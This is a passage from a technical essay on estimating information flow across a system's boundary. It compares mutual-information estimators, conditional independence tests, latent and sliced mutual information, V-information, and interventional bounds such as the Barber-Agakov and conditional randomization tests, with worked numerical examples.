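2. Predict E from V, A and P in the same way.
3. Multiply the two errors at each moment, and average the products.
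4. Divide the average by its standard error.

If the boundary is sealed and the regressions are accurate, the result is approximately standard normal. For the half-bit leak in the linear-Gaussian example, accurate regressions and 100 samples give about 5.8, which is a clear detection.

The two regressions can be fairly inaccurate, because only the product of their mean squared errors has to be small compared with 1/N. This is the test's main attraction, but the requirement becomes stricter as N grows. Suppose both regressions miss the same pattern, each by a tenth of the standard deviation of the remaining noise. This shifts the test statistic by about 1 with 10,000 samples. With a million samples the shift is about 10, and a sealed boundary would almost certainly appear to leak.

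The test scales well with the number of internal and environmental variables. Shah and Peters compute the statistic for every pair and take the largest. For 100 internal and 10,000 environmental variables, a simple correction for the million comparisons raises the alarm threshold only from 2.0 to about 5.5. The test scales less well with the number of coordinates in V, A and P. Without special structure, such as a sparse linear relationship, the smoothness of at least one of the two regression functions must be at least half that number. For 20 coordinates, that function must have roughly ten derivatives.

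Even with perfect regressions, the test detects only leaks that make the errors correlate on average. It misses the leak in the earlier example, where V′ depends on whether two switches in the environment match, because neither switch correlates with V′ by itself. Adding the product of the two switches as a variable would reveal the leak, but the analyst has to think of it without looking at the data used for the test.

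A related family of tests uses kernels (measures of similarity between data points) to compare whole distributions. He et al. traced the frequent false alarms of these tests to errors in the regressions. Tuning the kernel for V, A and P to make the test more sensitive could also increase the false alarms. When He et al. assumed the regressions were exactly right, they could construct a valid test that eventually detects every leak. So for these tests, the impossibility comes entirely from having to learn how the inside and the environment depend on the boundary.

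### Knowing one conditional distribution

A test can control false alarms at every sample size if the analyst knows exactly how one of the two variables depends on V, A and P. For example, an analyst who knows the distribution of E given V, A and P can generate artificial values of E for comparison. This approach makes no assumption about how the inside works, and it can handle many dimensions if the known distribution is easy to sample from. But the distribution is known mainly when an experimenter sets the environment at random, and nobody knows it for a recording of an organism in its natural surroundings.

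Such knowledge makes it possible to certify a leak, but not the absence of one. In *Floodgate*, Zhang and Janson (2020) studied a simpler measure of dependence than mutual information, the reduction in mean squared prediction error from knowing one more variable. In the linear-Gaussian example, the error in predicting V′ is 0.02 without E and 0.01 with it, so the reduction is 0.01.

If the distribution of E given V, A and P is known, their method turns any prediction of V′ into a large-sample lower bound on this reduction. A poor prediction loosens the bound but does not invalidate it. If the assumed distribution of E is slightly wrong, the bound may overstate the reduction, and the possible overstatement grows with the error in the distribution.

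An obvious upper bound on the reduction in error is the total error of a prediction made without E, which counts all the noise as influence from the environment. Zhang and Janson prove that no generally valid upper bound can do better, even if the analyst knows the joint distribution of E, V, A and P and has unlimited samples. If the leak in the example is closed, the true reduction is zero, but the upper bound is still at least 0.01, which is the true reduction when the boundary leaks half a bit.

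The reason is again that information can lie in distant digits. Apparent noise in V′ might be a function of the thirtieth decimal place of E, and no sample can rule this out. The infiltration could then be arbitrarily large, so a distribution-free upper bound would still have to be infinite. Zhang and Janson conclude that a tighter upper bound requires an assumption about how the outcome depends on the variable in question, such as smoothness or sparsity. For a boundary, the assumption would be about how V′ depends on E, which is the leak being bounded.

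## Low-dimensional structure and quantities that are easier to estimate

Guarantees for mutual information estimators fail because the information may lie in rare events or in digits far past the decimal point. Analysts therefore often assume that the variables depend on each other in a simple way, even when the recordings are complicated. For example, 500 thermometers around an organism each produce a reading at every moment, but if the readings all follow the same few air currents, the organism may respond to little else.

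If Y depends on X only through a summary f(X), then I(X;Y) = I(f(X);Y) by the data processing inequality, so an analyst can estimate the mutual information from f(X) instead of X. The latent dimension is the number of coordinates in the smallest such summary, and the ambient dimension is the number recorded for X. The analyst still has to find f, but every sample helps to find the same f, whereas a nearest-neighbour estimator needs separate samples around every point.

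### Ten latent dimensions out of five hundred

Abdelaleem and colleagues tested this idea on simulated data. They drew ten pairs of correlated normal variables that shared 4 bits in total. One neural network with fixed random weights turned the first members of the pairs into a 500-dimensional X, and another turned the second members into a 500-dimensional Y. With a critic trained on the InfoNCE bound, they estimated 4.1 ± 0.2 bits from only 256 samples.

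Other methods did much worse on the same data. The Kraskov estimator gave between 1 and 2.8 bits. MINDE-C gave 131 bits from 16,384 samples and failed completely with 256. The comparison favours critics because the data have the structure that a critic can exploit.

The method also failed when the 4 bits were spread over more latent dimensions. With 100 latent dimensions, it recovered only part of the information even with about 100,000 samples. With 500, the number of recorded coordinates, the estimate stayed far below 4 bits. Each pair of latent variables then carried only 0.008 bits, equivalent to a correlation of 0.11.

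Random matrix theory gives a rough explanation. In N samples of two unrelated sets of k variables, chance alone produces correlations of the order of √(k/N) between some combination of the first set and some combination of the second. A real correlation ρ stands out only if it is larger, so N must exceed about k/ρ². A weakly correlated pair carries about ρ²/2 nats, so k pairs share I ≈ kρ²/2. Substituting for ρ² gives the scaling rule

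N ∝ k²/I.

By this rule, detecting the same amount of information takes 2,500 times as many samples when it is spread over 500 latent dimensions instead of 10. With ten latent dimensions, detecting a leak of half a bit takes eight times as many samples as detecting a leak of 4 bits. The rule gives the number of samples needed to detect any dependence at all, and an accurate estimate takes more. Abdelaleem and colleagues derived the rule for normal variables, but their nonlinear simulations roughly followed it.

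They also tested pairs of images in which X was a rotated and rescaled handwritten digit and Y was a different example of the same digit under a noisy background. Each image had 784 pixels, but the two shared only the identity of the digit, which is log₂ 10 or about 3.3 bits. From 16,384 pairs they estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. Small colour photographs were harder. Estimates from a network trained from scratch were still rising at about 100,000 samples, while those from a network already trained to recognise photographs levelled off quickly, because it had learned from earlier data which features matter.

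### The estimation protocol

Abdelaleem and colleagues combine early stopping, subsampling and extrapolation in one procedure:

1. Start with InfoNCE and a separable critic, whose two networks each reduce their variable to a short list of features. If the estimate comes close to InfoNCE's ceiling, use larger batches or SMILE.
2. After each pass through the training data, compute the estimate on held-out samples. Choose the pass at which this held-out estimate peaks, and report the training estimate from that pass.
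3. Repeat with the data split into two separate subsets, then three, and so on up to ten. Average the estimates for each number of subsets, γ.
4. Increase the number of features until the estimates stop rising.
5. Plot the average estimate against γ. If the points lie close to a straight line, extend it to γ = 0, which corresponds to unlimited data. Otherwise drop the smallest subsets and try again, and if a straight line fits only for γ up to 5, report that estimation failed.

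Step 5 works if the bias is proportional to 1/N. Splitting the data into γ subsets leaves N/γ samples in each, so the bias grows in proportion to γ. If the averages are 3.8 bits from all the data, 3.6 from halves and 3.4 from thirds, the line through them reaches 4.0 bits at γ = 0.

Step 2 takes the final value from the training samples, although the usual precaution is to take it from fresh ones. Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that a critic fitted to one set of samples scores lower, on average, on a second set than a critic fitted to the second set would. The held-out value therefore tends to be too low, and in their simulations the training value was closer to the true value. But the training value isn't a lower bound on the mutual information, even on average.

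For high mutual information, they modified SMILE by adding noise to the critic's features and penalising features that stray far from a standard normal distribution. When the true value was 8 bits, ordinary SMILE increasingly overestimated it as the sample size grew, while the modified version stayed accurate from about 100 samples upwards.

### What the error bars leave out

The error bars come from the scatter of the subset estimates around the fitted line, so they can't show an error that is the same in every subset. On the simulated data with a true mutual information of 4 bits, the protocol gave 3.7 ± 0.1 bits from 16,384 samples, which is three error bars too low. Its estimate from 256 samples was closer to the true value.

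A critic that is too simple causes the same problem. On one benchmark, in which reversible transformations twist three-dimensional variables into spirals, the protocol gave 0.69 ± 0.04 nats when the true value was 1.02, even though the estimates passed the test for a straight line. Widening the critic's hidden layers from 16 to 256 neurons raised the result to 0.99 ± 0.05. Someone with real data could try wider critics too, but without the true value they wouldn't know when the critic was wide enough.

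Abdelaleem and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate may also be too low if some of the information lies in details too fine for the full sample to reveal. The protocol therefore doesn't certify its estimate in the sense of McAllester and Stratos, and a narrow error bar around zero doesn't show that no information crosses the boundary.

If the analyst randomly assigns moments from a recording of one organism to training and held-out sets, almost every held-out moment has a close neighbour in the training set, so a critic that has memorised the training data will look better than it is. Holding out long unbroken stretches of the recording reduces this problem.

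The tests cover ordinary mutual information. Estimating infiltration also requires a decision rule to supply the critic with artificial next states, and extrapolation removes only the part of that rule's error that shrinks as 1/N.

### Compressing the environment or the next state

An analyst can also compress the variables and then estimate the flow between the summaries. The effect depends on which variables they compress. Infiltration is I(S′; E | W), where S′ is the next viscera and active boundary (V′, A′) and W is the present system and boundary (V, A, P).

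Replacing the environment E with a summary f(E) can only lower the flow. The loss is

H(S′ | W, f(E)) − H(S′ | W, E),

which is never negative, because f(E) contains nothing that E does not. The same argument applies to a summary of S′. A flow between summaries is therefore evidence of a flow between the full variables, as long as W is complete.

However, a summary of the environment can lose all the information about V′. Suppose V′ depends on whether two independent, fair switches in the environment match. A summary that keeps the state of only one switch carries no information about V′, so the leak computed from it is 0 bits instead of 1.

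### Compressing the known variables

Compressing W is riskier, because it can create a false flow or hide a real one. Suppose the environment contains two independent fair bits, P currently holds a copy of both, and the next viscera, V′, copy them from P. Once P is known, the environment adds no information about V′, so the infiltration is zero. If the record keeps only the first bit of P, the environment still reveals the second bit of V′, and the infiltration computed from the record is 1 bit.

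A leak can go undetected if the recorded data omit part of V. Suppose V contains a random bit K, the environment contains an independent fair bit E, and V′ indicates whether the two match. Given K, the environment determines V′, so the infiltration is 1 bit. If the data omit K, V′ looks like a fair coin flip independent of E, and the apparent flow is zero.

The chain rule gives the error for any summary c of W:

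apparent flow − true flow = I(S′; W | c) − I(S′; W | c, E).

The first term is the information that the discarded part of W would add to a prediction of the next state made without E, and the second is the information it would add to a prediction made with E. The terms are 1 and 0 bits in the first example, and 0 and 1 bits in the second.

The formula also shows that a summary has to predict the next state as well as W does, both with and without E. Training it only to predict without E makes the first term zero at best, so the summary can still hide a leak. Training it only to predict with E makes the second term zero at best, so the summary can still make a leak appear where there is none. Samples can't prove that a summary meets both requirements, because a better predictor might find something useful in what the summary discards.

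Analysts often compress V by mistake, because the inside appears twice in the formula, as V and as V′, and it seems natural to use one network to compress the inside at every moment. Suppose the network drops an animal's memory of yesterday's weather, and the weather tends to persist. An action based on the memory then seems to come directly from today's weather. Dividing V, A and P into bins has the same effect.

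Even a very large set of measurements may not capture a system's full internal state. In *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations*, Gowri, Lun and colleagues (2024) studied mouse blood stem cells in which researchers had measured the activity of about 10,000 genes. Related cells had been separated on day 2 and had developed apart until day 6. If gene activity on day 2 fully described a cell's state, two related cells on day 6 could share no more information with each other than either shared with day 2. Gowri, Lun and colleagues estimated 0.98 bits between the two cells on day 6, and 0.31 bits between day 2 and day 6. Something absent from the measurements therefore seems to have influenced how the cells developed. The comparison is not conclusive, because compression may have lowered one estimate more than the other, but earlier work on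 these cells had reached the same conclusion.

### Latent mutual information

Gowri and colleagues obtained these estimates by compressing both variables and applying the Kraskov estimator to the results. They call the quantity latent mutual information. Compressing each variable separately could discard the information they share. If X and Y each have thousands of coordinates, all unrelated except for one pair that depends on each other, a network trained only to reproduce X can drop the coordinate that depends on Y with little increase in error.

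They therefore train the two summaries together. One network reduces X to eight numbers and another does the same for Y. Four more networks are trained to reconstruct X and Y from each summary, so the summary of X must help to predict both X and Y. They use half of the samples for training and the other half for the estimate, which keeps memorised pairs from creating spurious mutual information.

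In simulations where X and Y shared 1 bit of information through one correlated pair of coordinates, the Kraskov estimator on its own could not get within 0.1 bits of the true value with 10,000 samples once X and Y had 13 coordinates each. MINE failed to reach that accuracy starting at 25 coordinates, and InfoNCE starting at 37. Latent mutual information reached it with at most 4,000 samples for up to 50 coordinates. In other tests, its estimates from 2,000 samples were stable with up to 5,000 coordinates, though they became less accurate as the number of correlated pairs grew.

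The exact latent value never exceeds the true mutual information, and it is zero when X and Y are independent. It can be much too low for three reasons:

- The dependence may need more than eight dimensions on each side.
- The Kraskov estimator fails when the summaries are almost copies of each other.
- The training rewards predictions with a small squared error, so it favours information that shifts the average of the other variable. If a coin flip decides whether Y is X or −X, the best such prediction of Y is always zero.

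Abdelaleem and colleagues tested this method on their simulated data, which had 500 coordinates and 4 bits of mutual information. Their estimate was only 0.65 bits with 256 samples and 1.6 bits with 16,384.

Although each latent value is a lower bound, an estimate of infiltration can be too high because it is the difference between two of them.

### Sliced mutual information

A different approach replaces mutual information with a quantity that is easier to estimate. Goldfeld and Greenewald (2021), in *Sliced Mutual Information*, project X and Y onto random directions, which turns each into a single number, and average the mutual information of the two numbers over all directions:

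SI(X;Y) = average over θ and φ of I(θ·X; φ·Y).

Sliced mutual information never exceeds the true mutual information, and it is zero only when X and Y are independent. For smooth densities, the error with n samples and m random pairs of directions shrinks roughly as 1/√n + 1/√m, and the number of coordinates affects only the constants.

But sliced mutual information can shrink to almost nothing in high dimensions. Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Slicing*, calculated it for normal variables in which each coordinate of X correlates with one coordinate of Y. With 500 such pairs and a correlation of 0.65, the mutual information is 137 nats and the sliced value is about 0.0004. Even if Y is an exact copy of X, which makes the mutual information infinite, the sliced value is only about 0.001 nats. The values are this small because slicing compares a random combination of X's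 coordinates with an independently chosen combination of Y's, and the two are usually nearly uncorrelated.

If all 500 pairs are instead copies of a single pair, the mutual information falls to 0.27 nats and the sliced value rises to match it. Sliced mutual information would therefore be higher for one leak that hundreds of sensors record than for hundreds of separate leaks, where it would be close to zero. Goldfeld and Greenewald warn against using it as a stand-in for mutual information because the gap between the two can be arbitrarily large.

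Conditional sliced mutual information is worse suited to boundaries, because it also reduces the known variables to one random combination. Suppose a system's two perceptions, P₁ and P₂, are independent standard normal variables. The environment is currently equal to P₁, and V′ is 0.1P₁ plus independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. The boundary is sealed, but a random combination of P₁ and P₂ usually leaves much of P₁ unknown, so the conditional sliced value is 0.19 nats. As the number of irrelevant perceptions grows, the value approaches 0.35 nats, or half a bit, which is what an analyst would get with no record of P.

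### Predictive 𝒱-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from the observer instead. They fix a family 𝒱 of predictors in advance, such as all linear models or all networks of a certain size. (The letter has nothing to do with the viscera.) The 𝒱-entropy of Y is the smallest average log loss that any member of the family can achieve, and

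I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y | X),

where the first term covers predictions made without X and the second covers predictions made with it. Every predictor must be able to ignore X, so the difference is never negative. If 𝒱 contains all possible predictors, the result is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear predictions with normal errors of fixed size, the result is proportional to the variance that a linear regression explains.

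*Data Checklist* (2024) and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describe a conditional version, which measures what X adds for an observer who already knows another variable. For infiltration, it is the lowest log loss without E minus the lowest log loss with E, given V, A and P in both cases. McAllester and Stratos proposed the same difference of log losses, but here the misfits of the best predictors in the family are part of the quantity rather than errors.

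The change of definition makes a guarantee possible. Suppose every log-probability that a predictor can assign lies between −B and B. Then with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the value computed from N independent samples is within

4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

of the true 𝒱-information, whatever the distribution. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well members of the family can fit pure noise in N samples. It usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but it is larger for more flexible families. With B = 10 nats and a million samples, the second term is 0.065 nats at 99% confidence.

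For linear predictors, the error bound from Xu and colleagues' formula doesn't depend on the number of coordinates. If X and Y are vectors of length at most 1 and the coefficients are limited in the same way, the bound is 0.1 nats with about 170,000 samples. With this scaling, however, the 𝒱-information can't exceed 0.5 nats.

The guarantee works in both directions, so an analyst can certify that 𝒱-information is small, which is impossible for infiltration without further assumptions. However, the guarantee applies to the best predictors in the family, which training a neural network may not find. 𝒱-information, like any difference of log losses, can also be larger or smaller than the true flow.

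Unlike mutual information, 𝒱-information also depends on direction, since predicting Y from X may be easier than predicting X from Y. Processing can also increase it, because a calculation that the predictors in 𝒱 can't perform may make the data easier for them to use. Xu and colleagues regard this as an advantage, and their main example is encryption. An intercepted message contains a great deal of information about the sender's plans, but an observer who can't decrypt it learns nothing from it.

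### An encrypted leak

A leak can work in the same way. Suppose 128 switches in the environment take new random positions at every step, independent of V, A and P. The mechanism encrypts these positions with a good modern cipher, using a fixed secret key built into it, and stores the result in the next viscera. Someone who knows the key can calculate the next viscera exactly from the environment, but without seeing the environment they would find all 2¹²⁸ patterns equally likely. The infiltration is therefore 128 bits per step.

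If the cipher is secure, no feasible calculation can distinguish the encrypted patterns from random ones, even with a long list of inputs and outputs. A trained critic would find no difference between true and random pairs that generalized to new data. The protocol of Abdelaleem and colleagues would give estimates near zero for every subset, with a straight line and a narrow error bar. Latent mutual information would do no better, because neither summary would help predict the other variable.

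The exact sliced mutual information for the 128 switches is the full 128 bits, because a random weighted sum of the switches almost certainly has a different value for each pattern and so preserves all the information. But that information lies in the low-order digits of the two sums, so any practical estimate would be near zero. The guarantee of fast convergence doesn't apply here because it assumes smooth densities, which these sums don't have.

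𝒱-information depends on the family of predictors. If the family contains only predictors that somebody could find by training on the data, the 𝒱-information is near zero, and reporting zero is correct. An analyst who knows the cipher but not the key could instead define a family with one predictor for each possible 128-bit key. One of these predictors is right, so the 𝒱-information is essentially the full 128 bits. A few samples would normally be enough to identify the correct key, but the analyst might have to try up to 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys to find it, and more data would not make that computation feasible.

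Whether a value near zero is reassuring depends on who could use the information. If the system cannot decrypt what it has stored, the leak may be harmless for the moment. But if it holds the key, the relevant family is the one that describes the system's abilities, which may exceed the analyst's. Once the system decrypts the message, the analyst can easily find it by comparing the inside with the environment two steps earlier. However, information can also enter legitimately through perception over two steps, so this comparison alone would not show that the boundary had leaked.

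## What interventional data make possible

Some leaks are undetectable in observational data, which are recorded while a system runs by itself. No estimator can find them there because the flow is zero, even though the environment acts directly on the inside. Interventional data, which an experimenter produces by setting part of the environment at random, reveal such leaks and can also be used to certify large flows.

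### A leak that never shows

In the linear-Gaussian example, if V, A and P together determine E exactly, the standard deviation s of E given V, A and P is zero. Infiltration is then also zero, however strong the leak c is.

Suppose E is the air temperature and P is a sensor in an organism's skin that always matches it. The rule for the viscera then becomes

V′ = aV + (b + c)P + noise,

so the recording depends only on the sum b + c. An organism with b = 0.2 and c = 0 has a sealed boundary, and one with b = 0.1 and c = 0.1 has a leak, but their recordings have exactly the same distribution. Unlimited data would not tell them apart.

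An experiment distinguishes the two organisms. The experimenter sets the air temperature to a random value with a standard deviation of 1, drawn independently of V, A and P, and measures the viscera one step later. The new temperature acts on the inside while the sensor still shows the old one, so s is now 1. With σ = 0.1, the infiltration is zero for the first organism and half a bit for the second.

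Statistical tests that look for relevant variables have the same blind spot. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which an outcome depends on the sum of two independent normal variables, and the data also include their difference. Any two of these three variables determine the third, so none of them adds information once the other two are known, and all three count as irrelevant. Adding any noise to the difference makes the first two variables relevant again, but how much information each of them adds depends on the amount of noise. If the two variables and the outcome's own noise each have variance 1, and the noise in the difference has standard deviation 0.1, each variable adds only 0.005 nats. Near redundancy, which is common in nature while perfect redundancy is rare, therefore hides a leak almost as well.

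### Which histories count

Setting E at random changes φ, the distribution over histories. Choosing φ is a problem even without an experiment. For example, in Lenia, a cellular automaton with smoothly varying cell values, patterns called gliders hold together as they move. A glider that survives disturbances seems to have a boundary, but whether its infiltration and exfiltration reflect this depends on which histories φ includes.

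Suppose every history contains only a single glider, starting at a random place and moving in a random direction. Suppose also that the left half of the glider is labeled the viscera and the right half the environment, with a strip between them too thin to separate them. The left half reveals the glider's position and direction, which determine everything that happens next because Lenia is deterministic. The infiltration is therefore zero, even though the boundary cuts through the middle of the glider. Many other arbitrary divisions would also pass as boundaries, because the histories differ only in where the glider starts and which way it moves.

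Histories in which the glider meets bullets, food or other patterns rule out most of these accidental boundaries. A bullet that damages the right half leaves the left half unchanged at first, so the left half's state no longer predicts what will happen to it next. But someone has to decide which disturbances to include and how often they occur. Few people would give much weight to histories whose starting state is so finely tuned that everything dissolves into noise, yet the definition gives no reason to exclude them.

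One answer is to count only the histories that the world's stable mechanisms can produce. This includes histories with bullets if the world contains a gun that fires in random directions, and excludes histories that begin in the finely tuned starting state if no mechanism can produce that state. The analyst can also use a causal model of these mechanisms to choose which interventions to try, instead of waiting for the right disturbance to occur by chance.

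This argument is about how to choose φ, and it doesn't show that Critch's definition overlooks causes. The states in his definition include every detail of the world. If φ gives enough weight to histories with randomly fired bullets, it already contains natural interventions, and the flows reflect them. An experiment doesn't need a new definition either, because *«Boundaries», Part 3a* generates φ from a transition function and any starting distribution. Setting E at random amounts to restarting the same world from a different starting distribution.

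### Finding direct influences by experiment

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) developed an interventional method for a related problem, identifying which parts of a system are agents. They defined an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different consequences.

In the paper's main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three icy squares and can go left or right, but it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse gets it 70% of the time by going right and 30% of the time by going left. If the experimenters put the cheese mostly on the left and let the mouse find this out, the mouse will start going left. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt to a wider pipe, so it isn't an agent.

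The method starts by finding every direct influence between the variables. To find out whether X directly influences Y:

1. Hold all the other variables fixed at some setting.
2. Set X first to one value and then to another, and compare the distributions of Y.
3. Repeat for every setting of the other variables and every pair of values of X. If the distribution of Y ever changes, X influences Y directly.

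Holding everything else fixed blocks all indirect routes. For a boundary, the experimenter would hold V, A and P fixed, change E, and observe V′ and A′. If the boundary were sealed, changing E would never affect V′ or A′. This experiment would immediately reveal the leak in the temperature example, because the experimenter breaks the agreement between the air and the sensor.

Kenton and colleagues then identify decisions and goals by applying the procedure to the mechanisms behind the variables, such as the rule that places the cheese. They prove that the result is correct under five assumptions, including that agents always act optimally and that experimenters can impose any deterministic relationship between a variable and its causes.

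For measuring flows, the procedure has two drawbacks. It gives only a yes-or-no answer, but most real boundaries leak at least slightly, so the question is how much. It also assumes that the experimenter knows each distribution exactly. With 20 on-off variables, there are 380 ordered pairs and 262,144 settings of the other 18 variables for each pair, which makes about 100 million comparisons, each needing many trials. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient procedures exist but usually require further assumptions.

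Setting a variable once, after a system has settled into its behaviour, differs from changing a mechanism for long enough that the system can adapt. An experiment on a boundary can start as the first kind of intervention and become the second. If an experimenter randomises an animal's surroundings for weeks, the animal may learn to ignore them or to pay closer attention, and the experiment then measures the information flow of the adapted animal.

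### What randomising the environment changes

Nobody can hold the whole inside and boundary of a living organism fixed. If the experimenter draws E at random, nobody needs to. As before, let S′ be the next viscera and active boundary (V′, A′), and let W be the present system and boundary (V, A, P). If E is independent of W, the chain rule gives

infiltration = I(S′; E | W) = I(S′, W; E) ≥ I(S′; E).

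The ordinary mutual information between the random setting and the inside's next state never exceeds the infiltration. Not recording P can't create a false leak here, because the present P contains no information about the new setting. But a real leak can still go undetected if V isn't recorded.

The experimenter doesn't have to control the whole environment. Suppose they set only part of it, E₁, at random and independently of everything else in the present state. By the chain rule, the information that S′ carries about E₁ is at most the infiltration from the entire environment. Randomly setting a hundred switches in a room can therefore be enough to show that infiltration is large.

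Both results require the experimenter to read S′ one step after setting E₁, before the passive boundary can pass the setting on. The intervention must also leave the present boundary unchanged. If a lamp meant to warm the air also warms the sensor directly, P depends on the setting, and the experimenter may mistake ordinary perception for a leak.

### A lower bound from a known entropy

An experimenter who draws E₁ from a chosen distribution knows its entropy exactly. In the formula

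I(E₁; S′) = H(E₁) − H(E₁ | S′),

only the second term is then unknown. To bound it, the analyst trains a decoder q, a model that looks at S′ and gives a probability for each possible setting of E₁. Its cross-entropy is never below the true conditional entropy, so

infiltration ≥ H(E₁) − E[log 1/q(E₁ | S′)].

Barber and Agakov (2003) introduced this bound in *Information Maximization in Noisy Channels* to maximise the information that gets through a noisy channel. In TensorFlow, a widely used machine learning library, the function *lower_bound_barber_agakov* requires the user to supply the entropy as well as the decoder's log-probabilities.

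The bound is the difference between two log losses. The first uses the true distribution of the interventions, which the experimenter specified before the experiment, so a poor decoder only makes the bound looser.

Consider again the organism with 100 internal switches that each copy a different switch in the environment and get it wrong 11% of the time. The experimenter sets the environment's switches by 100 independent fair coin flips, so H(E₁) is 100 bits. For each switch, the decoder gives a probability of 0.89 to the state it reads inside and 0.11 to the opposite state. The calculation is as follows:

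1. A correct reading costs log₂(1/0.89) = 0.17 bits of log loss, and a wrong one costs log₂(1/0.11) = 3.18 bits.
2. In 10,000 held-out trials, the decoder makes an average of 11 errors per 100 switches. Its log loss is 50 bits per trial, so the estimated flow is 100 − 50 = 50 bits.
3. The number of errors in a trial lies between 0 and 100. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true average exceeds the observed one by more than 100 √(ln 100/20,000) = 1.52 errors with a probability of at most 1%.
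4. At 99% confidence, the true average is therefore at most 12.52 errors, which corresponds to a log loss of at most 54.6 bits.
5. The certified flow is 100 − 54.6, or about 45 bits.

The calculation makes no assumption about how the organism works, and the errors on different switches may depend on each other in any way. But it requires the analyst to fix the decoder before looking at the 10,000 trials. If the distribution of E₁ were unknown, no method could reliably certify more than 2 ln N + 5 nats, which is about 34 bits for N = 10,000 samples.

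| Trials | Certified with known entropy, bits | Ceiling without it, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35.5 | 27.1 |
| 10,000 | 45.4 | 33.8 |
| 100,000 | 48.6 | 40.4 |
| 1 million | 49.6 | 47.1 |

The advantage grows with the size of the flow. With 200 switches and a flow of 100 bits, 10,000 trials are enough to certify about 91 bits. Without a known distribution, the ceiling on what can be certified reaches 91 bits only at about 4 trillion samples.

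The decoder's confidence affects the result only modestly. If the decoder gave each reading a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.89, the estimated flow would fall from 50 to 46 bits. The margin for chance would also be somewhat wider, because each wrong reading would lower the estimate by more.

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent trials, which the experimenter can get by using separate organisms or resetting the same one. A single continuous run also works if every step uses fresh coin flips. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, a standard extension, then gives the same margin even though each state depends on the last. This margin applies to the average flow along the history that took place, rather than an average over all possible histories.

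### Why this doesn't contradict the theorem

McAllester and Stratos's theorem covers bounds valid for every joint distribution, but the known-entropy bound is valid only if the environment's switches are independent and fair. McAllester and Stratos note that the limit may not apply to bounds for particular distributions.

The proof for infiltration uses an imagined world with only N² different records, or 100 million for 10,000 samples. The switches in that world have an entropy of at most 26.6 bits, so no more than that can get in, and a certificate of 45 bits would be false. An experimenter who set the switches by flipping 100 coins knows that their entropy is higher, so the imagined world can't be the real one. The coin flips also rule out the possibility that all the switches always match, which would otherwise make it invalid to add up separate leaks.

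The settings therefore have to be truly random. If a computer generates the settings for each trial from a random 32-bit seed, at most 2³² settings can occur, so their entropy is at most 32 bits. A certificate of 45 bits would then be wrong, even if the settings passed every ordinary test of randomness.

This kind of experiment gives no useful upper bound. The flow from the 100 switches can't exceed their entropy of 100 bits, so the true value lies between 45 and 100 bits. A better decoder might raise the lower bound, but no decoder without the key could recover settings that the organism has encrypted.

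### The conditional randomization test

Before measuring a leak, an analyst may want to know whether there is one. For this purpose, Candès and colleagues proposed the conditional randomization test. Applied to infiltration, it works as follows:

1. Choose a score for how strongly the next inside depends on E, such as the number of switches that a decoder reads correctly.
2. Compute the score from the actual settings.
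3. Replace the setting in every trial with a fresh draw from its known distribution, given V, A and P. Leave the rest of the data as recorded, and compute the score again.
4. Do this 999 times. The p-value is the number of substitute scores at least as high as the actual one, plus 1, divided by 1,000.

If the boundary is sealed, the inside is no more related to the actual settings than to the substitutes. Apart from ties, the actual score is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000, so a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs at most 5% of the time. This holds for any number of trials and coordinates and for any score, even the output of a badly trained neural network, though a bad score makes the test more likely to miss a leak.

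Runge's local shuffle can only approximate such substitutes, whereas the randomization test draws them from the exact distribution.

For a single switch, one can calculate the p-value directly. If the inside matches the switch in 18 of 20 trials, the chance of at least 18 matches with a sealed boundary is 211 in 1,048,576, or about 0.0002.

The theorem of Shah and Peters doesn't apply to this test because the test uses knowledge that the theorem excludes. In Sutherland's example, setting E by coin flip breaks its agreement with the stripes in P. V′ then matches E only half the time if the boundary is sealed, but every time if there is a leak. With a sealed boundary, 20 matches in 20 trials would occur about once in a million experiments.

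Candès and colleagues assume that the distribution of an outcome's possible causes is known, and assume nothing about how the outcome depends on them. Classical statistics instead assumes a model of that dependence and little about the causes. Their approach suits cases in which researchers control the causes, such as experiments that switch off genes, or runs of a climate model with varied inputs. Researchers who don't control the causes may still be able to estimate their distribution from a lot of other data, but the test is then no longer exact. *Multivariate conditional randomisation tests with unknown covariate parameters* (2025) treats the case in which some parameters of that distribution are unknown.

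A related method, model-X knockoffs, shows where a boundary leaks. It gives every environmental variable a fake copy, called a knockoff, that has the same relationships with the other variables but no influence on the outcome. If the experimenter sets all the switches by independent coin flips, a second set of coin flips will serve as knockoffs. The analyst fits one model to the switches and knockoffs together and scores each switch by how much more important it appears than its knockoff. A switch that doesn't leak is equally likely to get a positive or a negative score. So if 60 switches score above some threshold and 5 score below its negative, about 5 of the 60 are probably false alarms. Candès and colleagues applied the method to genetic data on Crohn's disease, where they had to estimate the distribution of the genetic variants. They made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis.

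### Chosen inputs and worst-case inputs

The certified 45 bits describe the flow when somebody sets the switches by coin flips. In nature, the switches might rarely change, so the flow might be close to zero. In the linear-Gaussian example, setting E with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1 raises the infiltration from half a bit to 3.3 bits. Each figure is correct for its own φ. An ecologist would probably want the natural flow, but someone testing a container wants to know how much could get in, and the natural flow is a poor guide to that.

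The channel capacity is the largest flow that any distribution of inputs can produce. For a switch that the inside copies with 11% error, the capacity is half a bit, and setting the switch by fair coin flips achieves it. For the linear leak, capacity is infinite unless something limits the range of E, because a larger signal always carries more information over the same noise. If a leak behaves the same way at every step, then by Shannon's coding theorem, someone outside who knows its characteristics can send messages through it with almost no errors at any rate below the capacity. Through the 100 switches, they could send nearly 50,000 bits in 1,000 steps.

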